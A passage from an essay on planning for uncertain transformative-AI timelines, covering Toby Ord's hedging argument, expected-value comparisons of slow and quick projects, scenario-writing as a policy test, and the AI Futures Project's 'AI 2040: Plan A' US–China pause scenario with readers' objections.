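A single story can also tie planners to a single date. When Toby Ord divided Kokotajlo's probabilities by US presidential term in his essay for Forethought, the next term got the largest share, 35%, compared with 28% for the current one. A planner who prepares only for the next term ignores the other 65%. (The AI Futures Project's later forecasts put more weight on early dates, but the reasoning works with any such split.)

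Ord thought planners who prepared for one path would neither protect themselves against AI arriving early nor use the extra time if it came late. He recommended hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared then. He wanted governments, universities and civil society to do much more of this hedging.

Ord also worried that politicians would use uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date suited them. He compared this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Governments also can't wait until the date is clear, because Ord expects that to happen only once events are upon them, when most of the useful responses will no longer be possible.

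In a later interview, he described what the mayor should do if experts disagree about whether the eruption is one year away or ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because it can't build defences within a year. But it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, or it will have wasted the extra years if the eruption comes later.

Late arrival would favour projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or building an organisation. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. He also recalled that when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners.

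These projects succeeded, but many new organisations and research fields don't, so a fair comparison would use the average result of starting one. Still, Ord's argument requires only that some slow projects have very large benefits.

Ord, for example, thinks a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. A book project therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. Ord guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they take AI into account.

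The same calculation works with Kokotajlo's shares. Suppose a quick project does one unit of good no matter when AI arrives. A slow project that is ready by the end of the current term will be in time in 72% of cases, so to match the quick project it has to do at least 1.4 units of good in those cases. If it won't be ready until the end of the next term, it will be in time in only 37% of cases and has to do at least 2.7 units.

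One objection is that this treats a unit of good as equally valuable in every future. A reader of Ord's essay agreed with much of it but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. The reader argued that fewer people work on AI safety now than will later, so each can make more difference. The reader also thought that measures are easier to design for a world much like today's, and that early arrival is more dangerous.

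If the quick project does three times as much good when AI arrives during the current term, its average value rises from 1 to about 1.6 units. The slow project that is ready by the end of the term then has to do about 2.2 units of good to match it. This makes slow projects less attractive but doesn't rule them out. The result depends heavily on the factor of three, which nobody has measured.

The reader also expected work aimed at early arrival to carry over fairly well if AI came late, and thought work aimed at late arrival tended to carry over less well if AI came early. For example, a method for detecting hidden goals in AI systems that is ready in 2028 could still help in 2038, but a government department that takes ten years to build would not be ready if AI came in 2028. The strongest reason the reader saw for the opposite view was that work on making a good future even better may achieve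 more if there is more time to do it.

Another reader disagreed with Ord's belief that people in AI safety already hedge well against early arrival. This reader said that a lot of research on problems other than alignment assumes there will be plenty of time, and that almost none of it addresses how to solve those problems if time is short. The reader thought the best answer in that case was probably to pause AI development.

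Ord's later position accommodates some of these objections. He doesn't think every individual has to hedge against every date. He thinks people who can achieve something soon should do so, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. Together, governments and the AI safety community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date. One person can therefore sensibly prepare for a single story, but it can be dangerous for everyone to choose the same one.

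### When a plan needs too much luck

Planners can also go wrong by moving too far from their mainline. In 2022 Yudkowsky warned against plans that rely on several unlikely but convenient assumptions at once. Pessimists may be tempted by such plans because they can tell themselves that their work will matter only if they are lucky, so they may as well assume they will be.

Suppose a planner gives a 30% chance that AI will be easy to align, a 20% chance that the leading companies will cooperate and a 20% chance that governments will act in time. A plan that needs only AI to be easy to align can still be worthwhile if it does enough good in those futures. But if the three conditions are independent, a plan that needs all of them applies to only 1.2% of futures. To match the expected benefit of a plan that works in every future, it would have to do more than 80 times as much good in the futures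 where it applies.

The reader who suggested in the 2021 discussion that people work on less likely futures could therefore be right about one assumption and wrong about three. The planner may also not notice how the assumptions add up, because each seems reasonable on its own.

A detailed mainline would have an even lower probability than 1.2%, but that isn't a reason to reject a plan that uses one as an illustration. If the story has an AI company in California getting ahead of its rivals in March, a good plan will probably also work if the company is in London and the month is June. The probability that matters is that of the whole cluster of futures in which the plan works. Planners should focus on the details their plan depends on and largely ignore the rest.

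*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that people who propose a small policy think of a scenario in which it makes a difference, then ask how likely that scenario is and how far they had to "contort the mainline scenario into a pretzel" to get there. Even an improbable mainline is useful here, because planners can measure how far the other scenario departs from it.

### Using one story to find the gaps in a plan

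The AI Futures Project thinks that anyone who proposes a major AI policy should be able to write a plausible scenario in which it works. Writing the scenario resembles the consistency check from the 2022 MIRI discussion, but it tests a plan instead of a forecast. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether each company and government in the story is acting in its own interests.

One of the group's examples is the proposal that the United States should beat China to AGI. The writer Gwern has asked what America would then do with its lead. It could sabotage the Chinese programme, threaten military strikes, sell the technology to China, or simply enjoy rapid economic growth until China caught up. The proposal leaves that choice open, but anyone writing a story that continues after America wins has to make it.

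Governments have often responded to automation by retraining workers for new jobs. If AI can do all office work, a scenario writer has to decide where office workers go next. Some might move into manual jobs, but the writer then has to say how long AI researchers will take to build robots that can do those jobs too.

The method also changed one of the group's own plans. Its members wanted to write a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had AI systems that could program better than any human. They realised that each country would need a way to check that the other was complying, and that much of the necessary technology didn't exist. So earlier in the story they added an urgent programme to develop it. The exercise also led them to make verification a higher priority in their actual policy recommendations.

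The story made it obvious that a pause depends on good verification technology, because the events had to happen in order. A list of probabilities might not have revealed this. Someone could give the pause a 20% chance and the technology a 10% chance without noticing the dependence.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the test has limits. It compares a scenario to the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid. A client can reject a firm that has no blueprint, but having one isn't enough to win the contract. Similarly, a policy can work in one plausible story and still be a bad idea.

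Scenario writers may become more confident without noticing that they have skipped the hardest parts. Readers can't easily tell which details matter or how likely each one is, since it is hard to write a story in which something happens with a 38% probability. The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest risk may be relying too much on one scenario. It therefore recommends choosing policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds, and writing several scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points.

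A reader also objected to testing a scenario by whether everyone in it follows their interests. Governments sometimes act on impulse or pride, and the reader thought one leader publicly insulting another could change AI policy even if neither country's interests had changed. A scenario in which everyone behaves sensibly could therefore make a fragile agreement look stable.

### *AI 2040* as a plan

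The AI Futures Project published the scenario it had been working on, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and researchers use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe. *AI 2040* also sketches alternatives, including a race at full speed and an indefinite halt.

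The writers put the chance of something like Plan A happening at only 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it did. The story describes a future they want people to aim for, so readers who treat it as a forecast will make a different mistake from the one many of them made with *AI 2027*.

An unlikely path can still be worth pursuing. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 60% without the deal and 15% with it. If campaigners and officials could raise the chance of the deal from 10% to 20%, they would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points. The deal would still probably not happen, so they should also ask whether their preparations would help or do harm without it.

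The plan includes some protection against its own failure. Under the deal, countries would keep building data centres, so a race that restarted after the deal collapsed could move faster than before. To prevent this, each side would be able to shut down or destroy the other's new computing power if the deal broke down. America might build data centres in Mongolia, and China in Canada, so that either side could destroy the other's without attacking its home territory.

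The detail let readers look for gaps. One pointed out that the American government never takes over the AI companies in the story, although it would have political reasons and existing legal powers to do so. This reader doubted that a government would leave superintelligence in private hands if it believed superintelligence was coming and was as dangerous as the writers think. Another asked why countries with enough political will for Plan A couldn't dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project could then gain a larger advantage.

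Readers also objected to the plan's requirement that companies publish their AI research, which is meant to help safety researchers and make dangerous work easier to detect. One worried that people could use the published techniques to make freely downloadable AI models much more dangerous. Another noted that governments could destroy a data centre in Mongolia if the deal collapsed, but couldn't make everyone forget ten years of published research if publishing it turned out to be a mistake.
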